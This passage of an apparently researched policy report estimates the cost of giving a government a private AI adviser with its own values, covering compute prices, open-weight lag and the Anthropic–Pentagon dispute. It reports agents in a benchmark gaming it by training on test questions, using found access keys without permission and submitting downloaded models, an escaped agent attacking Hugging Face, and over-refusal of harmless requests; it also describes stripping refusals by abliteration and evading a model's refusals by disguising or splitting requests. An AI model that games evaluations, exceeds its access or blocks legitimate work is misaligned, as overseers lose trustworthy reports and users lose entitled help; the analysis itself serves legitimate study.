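| Commissioning a developer | Whatever the contract grants | Usually millions of dollars or more | A few people to specify and test | Months or years | States, large firms, very rich people | Whatever the developer agrees to and can deliver |

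The staff numbers and times are rough judgments based on the few projects that have disclosed theirs. The costs are based on simple arithmetic and what those projects spent.

### Using a supplier's model

The political tests of prompted models showed that instructions can greatly change a model's stated opinions, so the ministry may get a different verdict as well as fewer objections. But the supplier's rules still take priority over the ministry's instructions, and the supplier can replace the model at any time.

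Fine-tuning through a supplier has been cheap for years. In 2023 David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, used OpenAI's service to turn a GPT-3 model into RightWingGPT, which gave conservative answers to political questions. He trained it on about 5,000 examples and put the computing cost at under $300. GPT-3 is now obsolete, but the method still works on newer models. Graham and colleagues shifted GPT-4.1's responses by training it on only 200 answers. In 2025 OpenAI charged $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) to train GPT-4.1, so training on 50 million tokens would cost $1,250.

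The supplier can see every training example, though, and can reject a file full of plans that ignore evicted families. The customised model also runs on the supplier's computers, under the supplier's usage terms. The ministry therefore gets only the new values that the supplier allows.

### The arithmetic of training

Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Many large models use only some of their parameters, also called weights, to process each token, and those are the active ones. The 6 comes from about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training process works out how to correct it.

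An Nvidia H100 chip has a nominal peak of about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, uses this figure to convert operations into dollars. Real training runs fall well short of the peak. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the peak, one chip-hour provides 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations.

Suppose the ministry's engineers take an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. They train it on a thousand clearance plans of 5,000 tokens each, ten times over, for a total of 50 million tokens. This takes 6 × 49 billion × 50 million operations, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁹, which is 10 chip-hours. Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes 300,000 times as much compute. The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives an estimate, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, over a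 hundred times as many as that pretraining run.

An H100 chip rents for $2.82 an hour, averaged across many sellers, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a similar figure for completed rentals in mid-October, but a median of $3.53 for advertised rates. Buyers who rent on demand can pay more. The cloud company Nebius raised its list price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

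| Job | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost at $2.82 | Cost at $4.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 50 million tokens | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 10 | $29 | $46 |
| Pretraining on 15 trillion tokens | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 million | $8.6 million | $14 million |
| A run as large as Grok 4's | 5 × 10²⁶ | 350 million | $980 million | $1.6 billion |

Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports an estimate by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that H100 rental prices rose 35% in 2026. This matters little to a ministry that only wants to fine-tune a model, since even a doubling would add only $29 to the cost. For a training run like Grok 4's, the difference between the two prices in the table is almost $600 million.

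A buyer on that scale may also be unable to find enough chips. It would need about 145,000 H100s running at once to finish 350 million chip-hours of work in 100 days. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that on-demand capacity was sold out in the spring of 2026, when the hourly price of a one-year contract had risen from $1.70 to $2.35 in five months.

### What real projects used

Disclosed projects suggest that the formula gets the scale of compute right but underestimates the cost. For V3, a model with 37 billion active parameters that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, the formula predicts about 2.3 million chip-hours. In its technical report, DeepSeek reported 2.66 million for pretraining and 2.79 million in total, using H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. It estimated the cost at $5.6 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour and excluding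 earlier research and experiments.

Switzerland's Apertus is a better guide to what a state would spend. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, built it for public use and published the data, the code and a charter of the values they wanted it to have. *Apertus* (2025) estimates that training the 70-billion-parameter version on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations. At the speed assumed above, that would take 4.7 million chip-hours and cost $13 million. The main run used around 6 million chip-hours. The team thinks a similar run, with normal overheads, would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips, which is 8.8 million chip-hours, or $25 million. That is nearly twice the amount calculated from the operation count.

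The main run also accounts for only part of the compute a project needs. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Swiss team pretrained its models further on text, images and sound. The logged production runs took about 2 million chip-hours, but the project was allocated 9 million. The rest had to cover post-training, evaluation, small experiments and idle time. The project may not have used its full allocation, so its total use may have been less than 4.5 times that of the production runs. Even so, a ministry that budgeted only for the final run would probably run out of chip-hours.

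Further pretraining of this kind costs less than starting from scratch. Training the larger Apertus model on another 2 trillion tokens took about 1.5 million chip-hours, worth $4.2 million. A leader who wanted the state's archives to influence its adviser, as Putin does, could add them at this stage. The model would keep much of what it had learned from its original training text, including moral judgments.

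At the top of the range, Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours and cost $490 million, at rents of about $2 an hour. At $2.82 an hour, the same chip-hours would cost about $690 million. The formula gives more chip-hours, because Epoch's estimate implies a higher rate of work per chip, about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Epoch warns that its estimate rests largely on vague public statements by xAI. The run also used an estimated 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, against about 5 for Apertus. Over 100 days, Grok 4's use would average 129 megawatts, so a buyer needs a power supply as well as chips.

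Some good models have cost less. According to Epoch AI, comments from Anthropic suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. But training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a ministry that could barely afford to match the frontier one year would probably fall behind the next year.

### What it costs to change the values

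Nearly all of this money goes on teaching a model language, facts and skills. Post-training costs far less. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 from V3's base version, mostly by reinforcement learning (training by reward). This took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour, according to the account DeepSeek published in *Nature* in 2025. The 6 × N × D formula would underestimate the compute for such a job, because the model has to generate many answers to learn from.

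Xu and colleagues spent even less on the step that taught the smaller Apertus model its charter. The model answered a question, and a second model read the answer alongside the charter and wrote comments on how to improve the answer. Training then moved the first model towards the answer it would have given if it had seen those comments. The step used 8,354 questions and took two hours on 128 chips, which is 256 chip-hours, or about $720.

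An earlier step affected the larger model's values more, although it did not use the charter. Its judges scored answers on general qualities such as helpfulness, yet it raised the model's score for following the charter by 21 points. The final run of this step cost less than $20,000 in chip time. Post-training also made the model much more cautious. On a set of requests that sound risky but are mostly harmless, it refused 2.9% after the first stage of post-training and 67.6% by the end.

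Refusals are also easy to remove. Xu and colleagues removed them from a copy of every release candidate so that testers could see what the model could do without them. They used "abliteration", which finds the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to refusing and removes it. If a university team does this as a routine safety check, a ministry with a copy of the weights can do it too.

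Independence from other people's models is harder to achieve. Both judges in the Apertus project were Qwen models from Alibaba, so the Swiss model depended on a Chinese firm's models to interpret the Swiss charter. Xu and colleagues also tried using the model as its own judge. It then followed the charter better, winning 73.2% of comparisons against 67.4% with the Qwen judge, but did about 3% worse on mathematics. They chose Qwen, but a ministry that cared more about its values than about mathematical performance could let the model judge itself.

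Even pretraining from scratch did not fully separate Apertus from other models. In some languages, its outputs occasionally name another company as its maker. Xu and colleagues think the likely cause is web text written by other models. If a model can pick up a false identity this way, it could also pick up some of the public models' moral habits.

### Memory, data and failed runs

Fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model would cost far more than the $29 price of ten chip-hours, because the model will not fit on one chip. A saved copy of the 70-billion-parameter Apertus takes up 132 gigabytes, or 1.2 terabytes with the extra numbers that training keeps for each parameter. In the same proportion, a trillion-parameter model would need about 17 terabytes, which is the memory of more than 200 H100s. In theory, 200 chips would finish the job in three minutes, but the engineers would spend hours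 loading the model, fixing errors and starting again. A day on 256 chips costs about $17,000.

States and firms could reduce the hardware they need by training only a LoRA add-on instead of all the model's weights. They would then mainly need enough memory to hold the weights, about 2 terabytes, which fits on four servers with eight chips each. Those servers cost about $2,200 a day.

Running the adviser on the same four servers all year would cost the ministry about $790,000, however much the minister used it. The ministry could halve this by storing each weight less precisely, or it could choose a smaller model. Even so, running a large private adviser for a year is likely to cost far more than the computing that changed its values.

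The training examples also cost money. If an official needs a day to write each clearance plan, a thousand plans take one person more than four years of work. The ministry could have a public model write them instead, but that is distillation, which can pass on the concerns the minister wants to remove.

Large training runs fail often. The main stage of further pretraining for the larger Apertus 1.5 model ran in 65 separate segments because jobs crashed or lost their place on a shared machine. Start-up time, saving and stalls made this training about 30% slower overall than its normal running speed.

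Switzerland could absorb such losses because it already had the Alps supercomputer. According to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), the main part of Alps contains 10,752 of Nvidia's GH200 chips and has about 105 petabytes of storage. Renting that many H100s for a year would cost about $265 million. But at the speed assumed above, all of Alps's chips together would need 3.7 years for a training run the size of Grok 4's. A small rich country can therefore pretrain its own model, but not one on the scale of the largest runs.

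### The people

Changing a model's values takes very few people. Graham and his two co-authors did it to GPT-4.1, and the skills to fine-tune a small open-weight model are now fairly common among programmers. Pretraining teams are much larger. Xu and colleagues list a core team of 23 and about 90 other contributors, besides leaders and advisers. DeepSeek's report on V3 names roughly 200 people, including staff who labelled data or handled legal compliance.

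These projects most needed people who had trained a large model before. At one point, training on 1,024 chips slowed to about a tenth of its normal speed, but only when it restarted from a saved copy. Engineers at CSCS traced the fault to a limit in the network software, and they found it sooner because they had seen a similar problem while training the first Apertus. A ministry starting now would have no such experience.

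Mistakes in post-training can be harder to notice, because the model still works. When the Swiss team tried to teach the charter to its larger model, the model got worse at mathematics, so the team released it without that step. The team later discovered that two stages of training had used inconsistent settings for splitting text into tokens. With the settings corrected, the charter step did almost no damage, though it achieved less than in the smaller model. A less expert team might have missed the error and concluded that a model couldn't be taught the ministry's values without getting worse at mathematics.

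Evaluation takes skilled people too. The Swiss team used about 50 kinds of test, and manual testing still found faults that those tests had missed. A ministry would need its own tests to check whether the adviser leaves out the families, whether it has started giving callous answers on other subjects, and whether it can still predict a riot. Machine-learning engineers don't usually know which omissions would matter in a clearance plan, so housing lawyers and planners would have to help.

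Pay varies widely. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such offers go to a few people who might improve on the best current models, and the ministry does not need them to fine-tune an existing model. Five good engineers at $400,000 each would cost the ministry $2 million a year, more than twice as much as running the adviser. A hundred people at $300,000 each would cost $30 million a year, more than the chip time for an Apertus-sized training run.

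A ministry that cannot hire engineers can commission a developer that already has them. Few prices are public, but when OpenAI began offering custom models in November 2023, it told applicants that prices started at $2–3 million and that the work could take several months. Larger clients pay more, and the US military's 2025 agreements with four AI companies had ceilings of $200 million each. The British organisations helping to design Cosine's Lumen model are instead sharing one developer, which should lower the cost for each of them. However, a shared model cannot reflect every client's private values.

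### Whether AI agents can do the work

If AI agents, models that can write and run code by themselves, could do the training, a minister might need hardly any engineers. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tested this by giving each agent a small base model, a benchmark and ten hours on one H100 GPU. The agent had to post-train the model to score as high as possible on the benchmark. When the test came out in March 2026, the best agent's models averaged 23.2%, while the versions post-trained by the models' own developers averaged 51.1%.

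Agents have improved since then. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports results for one of these base models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The base model scored 4.5% and Alibaba's finished version scored 44.8%. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 27.5%, and one running on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5%, about four-fifths of the way from the base model's score to the finished version's. Each attempt would cost about $28 in chip time.

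But the GPT-5.6 Sol agent's model did poorly on open-ended requests, a weakness that matters for an adviser and doesn't show in the average. It scored 13.6% on ArenaHard, which tests answers to difficult requests of this kind, against 49.2% for Alibaba's version. It beat Alibaba's at calling software tools, by 93.5% to 84%. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did much better on ArenaHard, with 37.2%, but worse overall. Agents seem to do best where a program can check the answer, and no program can check the answer to a minister's question about whether to clear a settlement.

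*PostTrainBench* also reports that some agents cheated. They trained on the test questions, used access keys they had found to generate data without permission, or downloaded a finished model instead of training one. The last would be a particular problem for the ministry, which could order an adviser free of the public models' values and receive a public model under a new name, with scores that looked excellent. The ministry would need someone on its staff who could detect this.

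No agent in these tests had to change a model's moral disposition. The minister would first have to turn what he wants into a score, and an agent could improve a badly designed score without doing what he wants. If the score penalised every mention of the families, for example, the agent could teach the model to write "occupants" instead. The tests also don't cover huge models spread over hundreds of chips, where the Swiss team had its worst trouble. For now, agents probably let a team of ten do the post-training work of a larger one, but the team still needs people who can judge the result.

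### The scarcest resource on each route

A ministry that instructs a public model, or fine-tunes one through a supplier, can easily afford the fees and needs hardly any staff, but it can give the model only the values that the supplier permits.

With an open-weight model, the ministry no longer needs the supplier's continuing consent, and cost is still a minor obstacle. It needs good training examples and staff who can tell whether the training did what the minister wanted and nothing else. It also needs a developer to have published a model good enough for its purposes, which spending more on fine-tuning cannot guarantee.

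A ministry that redoes post-training has to teach the model every skill and habit the original developer would have taught it, so experienced staff become the main constraint. The ministry also needs a base model, and some developers release only the post-trained version, as OpenAI did with its open-weight GPT-OSS models.

Apertus shows that a small rich country can pretrain a model that takes $25 million worth of chip time, if it has a supercomputer and about a hundred people to work on the project. For a model on the scale of Grok 4 or larger, the constraint is the supply of chips and electricity, and even a government with a billion dollars to spend might have to wait for them.

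A ministry can overcome most of these shortages by paying a willing developer to build the model, if it can find one. But it may still lack staff who can check whether the resulting model has hidden loyalties or is a public model under a new name.

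## How much worse a private adviser would be than the best public one

A private adviser can do exactly what the minister ordered and still give him worse advice than the public model it replaced. A few companies own the best models and don't release the weights, so a ministry that wants its own weights usually has to start from a weaker model. How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best ones, and on whether the minister's questions require abilities the weaker model lacks.

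### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind, using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, compared with an average of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

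This method favors open-weight models, because Epoch treats one as level with an older model if it scores higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. If the open-weight model must score higher in the actual data, the lag grows to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier.

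Epoch warns that the true gap may be larger. Companies with closed models do not always release their best ones, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that faults at the companies hosting the open models may have lowered those models' scores on the private tests.

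Government testers have found similar lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged that GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model on hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on narrow tasks and a model nearly seven months older on long simulated attacks. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

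AISI cautions that these results don't measure other capabilities, so the lag in planning or moral advice may not be four to seven months. It also declined to predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. Its follow-up with CAISI, the American centre, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that Moonshot's next major model was significantly less capable than the newest frontier models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the lag on cyber tasks was six to seven months by October.

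On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, introduced a new version of its Intelligence Index, with 60% of the weight on tests that have private questions or answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. The previous version of the index had shown a gap of 3 points instead of 12. Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, and the best models that a ministry could download scored 32, less than Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5.

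Moonshot then published the weights in early November, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. This cut a ministry's shortfall from 26 points to 12, but it soon grew again. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65, which would put Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 points behind if both scores come from the same version of the index.

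An overall score also hides large differences between tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest of all the models on one test of command-line work, but scored 34% on scientific research tasks, where GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Scores also depend on the effort setting. Opus 5.5 scored only 35 at its lowest setting, which costs about a tenth as much per task as its highest. A minister with a well-run private model could therefore have a more capable adviser than a citizen who uses the best public model on a cheap setting.

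The ministry's own work adds to the lag. If its engineers take three months to retrain and test each new open-weight model, an adviser built on a model four to six months behind will be seven to nine months behind when it is ready. The retraining may also have made the adviser less capable.

### What a few months' lag means for advice

A lag in months measures how long ago the frontier was at the open-weight model's current level. How much worse the model is also depends on how far the frontier has moved since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June, using an older version of the Artificial Analysis index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, which a closed model had first reached only 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Fable 5 had just raised the frontier to 60, so the gap was 9 points despite the short lag. If the frontier had risen a third as fast, the same lag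 would have meant a gap of 3 points.

A fixed gap in ability can be trivial or serious, depending on how hard the question is. On the scale that CAISI uses to compare models, a difference of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. Suppose the minister's private adviser is 400 points below the best public one. If the public model has a 99.9% chance (odds of 999 to 1) of noticing that evicted families will need somewhere to sleep, the private model has a 99% chance (99.9 to 1), and the minister will hardly notice the difference. But if the public model has a 50% chance of foreseeing how an appeal court will treat an obscure land title, the private model has a 9% chance.

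The newsletter Interconnects describes a similar pattern in the market for models. Once an open model can do a task, its low cost makes it attractive, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Open models have probably been able to draft eviction notices for a long time, but they probably can't yet predict how thousands of people, three courts and a contractor will react to a clearance.

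The minister may also have opponents who use better models. If the families' lawyers consult a frontier model and the ministry relies on one that is eight months older, the lawyers may find a flaw in the order that the ministry missed, even if the ministry's model was excellent when it was new.

### When the best models are out of reach

The comparison so far has assumed that the minister can use the best public model, but in June 2026 many people could not. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from providing its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and, as Fortune (2026) reports, Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers because it could not check users' nationality, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's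 Fable and Mythos models*.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and given Mythos 5, which has fewer, to selected partners for defensive security work. The US government imposed export controls after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards that let them use it to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic replied that most of its models could find the same flaw. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

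The US government let Anthropic restore Fable 5 from 1 July after the company added safeguards and promised the government more early access to its models (Moon, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*). OpenAI had meanwhile limited the first release of a new model to the United States (Digital Journal, 2026, *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*).

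A foreign ministry that depended on Fable 5 would have lost it for 19 days, or about 5% of the year, and could have used Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 in the meantime. That is a small loss over a year but a larger one if it falls in the week of the clearance, and the ministry cannot know how long the next restriction will last. If the US government withheld every new model from foreign users for six months, those who used American public models would be about as far behind as those who used open-weight ones. A foreign state would then lose little quality by leaving the public models.

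An opinion article in the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah (2026) uses the June suspension to argue that services such as defence and health care cannot depend solely on access that another country can cut off overnight, and that institutions should move sensitive work to open-weight models on their own servers. Turkey already has a national platform that offers 11 such models through one interface. The article acknowledges the costs, including hardware, security and staff who know how to run large models.

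A supplier can use filters to withhold some of a model's abilities from customers who still have access to it. Since July Anthropic has passed some suspicious cybersecurity requests to a less capable model, and it admits that harmless requests will sometimes trigger this. Daily Sabah, citing Nvidia, reports that closed models' filters could not distinguish Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from the escaped OpenAI agent attacking it. Hugging Face therefore ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 of the agent's actions. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this account because it sells the chips that private models run on. Still, a weaker model that answers can be more useful than a stronger one that does not. Questions about evictions are unlikely to trigger a cybersecurity filter, but a supplier could build filters for other subjects.

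### Whether moral advice needs a frontier model

There is little direct evidence on whether more capable models give better moral advice. None of the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index measures the quality of moral advice. The studies of whether more capable models have more coherent values gave mixed results, and a model with perfectly consistent preferences can still give terrible advice.

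On the website Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. In late November the top model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had a rating of 1527, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 had 1488, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). That 39-point gap implies that users would choose Gemini's answer about 56% of the time. Many people would therefore barely notice a move to an open-weight model in ordinary conversation. But the votes are only indirect evidence about the quality of moral advice, because a minister may prefer an answer that flatters him to a better one.

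Moral advice involves several kinds of work, which probably require different amounts of ability. A small model can identify the loss of a home as a serious harm, but it may miss evidence in 2,000 pages of surveys and land records that the rehousing site floods or that a village council has a customary claim. The final step is to weigh the families' interests against the city's. A more capable model may be better at finding inconsistencies in the minister's reasons at this step, but no better at judging how much a riverfront is worth.

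A better experiment would hide a fixed number of morally important facts in a long case file, give the file to models of different ability, and count how many of the facts each model raised. This would measure noticing separately from judging. Judgement is harder to grade, because whoever writes the marking scheme has to decide what good advice is. A ministry that wrote its own scheme could easily rate its compliant adviser above every other model.

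How much an owner loses by using a weaker model also depends on what he wants it for. A minister who wants reassurance needs only a fluent model that agrees with him, so he loses almost nothing by giving up the best public one. A minister who wants an adviser from his own moral tradition to catch his mistakes needs it to find facts he has overlooked, and a weaker model will miss more of them.

### A frontier planner and a private moral adviser

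An owner might try to avoid the loss by using one model for moral questions and another for practical ones. The minister would ask his private adviser whether the clearance is justified, then ask a frontier model how to carry it out. Other ways of dividing work between models are already common. Meta sells a cheap model for repetitive tasks that a larger model plans, and Daily Sabah suggests keeping sensitive work on an institution's own servers while using outside models for the rest.

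Having a private model delegate planning to a public frontier model works well when the tasks are harmless by themselves. The frontier model will estimate the cost of a flood wall or check a demolition budget without being told what the minister thinks of the affected families. Extra ability is also most likely to help with these tasks. If the frontier model adds a paragraph of moral objections, the private model can delete it before the minister reads the plan.

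If the planner refuses, the minister could describe the clearance as a voluntary relocation, but a planner told that the families are willing will leave out the police, the lawsuits and the riots, which he most needed a capable model to foresee. He could instead split the plan into innocuous questions, such as how many lorries 4,000 households need. Somebody then has to combine the answers into a plan, which is the hardest part of planning. If the private model does it, its ability limits how good the plan can be.

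A frontier model that cooperates in planning can still bring its own values into the plan. Suppose the plan involves 1,000 decisions, such as how much notice to give each street, and the ministry refers 20 of them to its private adviser and leaves the other 980 to the frontier model. The private model could review them all, but a weaker model may struggle to tell whether a stronger one chose an option because it was efficient or because it was kinder to the families.

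Deleting objections is risky too, because some of them are also forecasts, such as the warning that displaced families will spread disease. If the private model removes that warning, the minister loses information he used a frontier model to get, but if it keeps the warning, he still hears much of the objection.

The arrangement suits a government that wants to add a moral view better than one that wants to remove one. If a ministry's private adviser can explain the customary law, the ministry can tell the planner to include consultation with the village council, without disguising the project or censoring the answer. The minister who wants the families left out has to hide his purpose from the planner or check its work with a weaker model, and either way he loses some of the ability he kept the planner for. He might do better to use a private model for both planning and moral advice and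 accept that it lags behind the best public one, especially once open-weight models can plan a clearance well enough.

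## Whether suppliers, staff, models or the law can refuse

A housing ministry that can pay for a private adviser, and can accept one that lags behind the best public models, still needs a company to sell it a model or publish the weights, engineers to do the training, and laws that allow the work. The engineers may also want an AI model to help them. A dispute between the US military and Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what happens when a supplier refuses a rich state.

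The two sides argued mainly about usage terms, less about refusals and hardly at all about moral advice. The case is therefore good evidence about whether a state can get a model to carry out its requests, but weak evidence about whether it can get one that shares its moral judgement.

### Claude Gov

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since November 2024, at first through the data company Palantir, according to the court ruling reproduced in *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how these models differ from the commercial ones.

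The commercial models have the usual three layers of control: trained values, filters and usage terms. In Claude Gov, a monitor replaces the filters. It records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

The usage policy for the military was also looser than the one for the public. By January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, but Anthropic could enforce these two limits only through the contract, because it could not read the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

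Refusals had already caused some trouble in 2025, when a commercial Claude model declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and its contractors to fix this. *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a partisan opinion article in PJ Media, reports that, according to court records, Claude refused government requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. Claude Gov, by contrast, can analyse documents marked "Top Secret".

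Anthropic was thus willing to remove refusals that hindered what it saw as an agency's proper work. A supplier might do the same for a housing ministry whose model refused to discuss how many police a clearance needs. But an analyst who asked Claude Gov whether an operation was right might still get much the same moral considerations as a member of the public would.

### Anthropic's two limits

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and made similar agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic had already gained clearance to support top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting, with its usage limits in place.

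That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

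Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research and engineering. He argued that surveillance law was written before AI changed what was possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also thought Claude could not yet be trusted to make lethal decisions on its own, because a mistake would be so grave. In the complaint reproduced in *anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, Anthropic says it never tested Claude for either use.

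These warnings are partly about the product's current limits. If a later Claude model proved reliable enough to choose targets, Anthropic would have to drop this objection or find another. But the company also said that giving up the limits on use would contradict its "deeply held values", an objection that better engineering would not remove. Similarly, a supplier that refuses to help a housing ministry because its model is bad at planning clearances has only postponed its help, while one that thinks the clearance is wrong may never agree.

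The Pentagon argued that no company should be able to veto lawful military operations. Michael said that in a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits, but only if officials called the company in real time to ask. A commander would understandably dislike this arrangement. Thayer (2026) argues more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. He says a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of an essential system creates uncertainty for the people who depend on it.

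Distrust grew after an Anthropic executive asked a military software contractor about Claude's role in an operation. Press reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), a partisan account that quotes the court's opinion at length. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude, and nobody has shown that the company tried to stop it.

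### The threats

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

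As Judge Lin's order points out, these threats are hard to reconcile. The Pentagon had to treat Anthropic as a danger to national security in order to exclude it, but as essential to national security in order to compel it.

A government could remove the two limits by forcing a company to sign a different contract, because they existed only in the contract. Compulsion would be less effective at changing a model's moral judgement, because skilled people would have to spend weeks or months retraining the model, and do the work well. Reluctant engineers could follow every instruction and still produce a poor model, and officials might struggle to tell whether this was deliberate.

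Amodei refused on 26 February. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving those that relied on them six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Agencies outside the dispute, including the Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, complied within days.

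The government later described the designation more narrowly in court than Hegseth had announced it. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the government's lawyers accepted that military contractors could still use Claude for other work. Under the designation, a contractor could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, they accepted, although the Pentagon could forbid this separately.

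Negotiations also continued. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model offered for defensive cybersecurity, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the administration defended the designation in court in May while working out how to adopt Mythos.

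A supplier whose model is much better than the alternatives can refuse some requests without losing its customers. But this advantage lasts only until a more willing supplier catches up, and a company with a mediocre model never has it.

### OpenAI's agreement

On 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes", but *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two closely resemble Anthropic's limits.

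The published contract wording ties these lines to existing rules. The military may not use OpenAI's system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule required human control of a weapon, the clause would not forbid using the system to direct it independently. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* concludes that the deal permits whatever the government considers legal.

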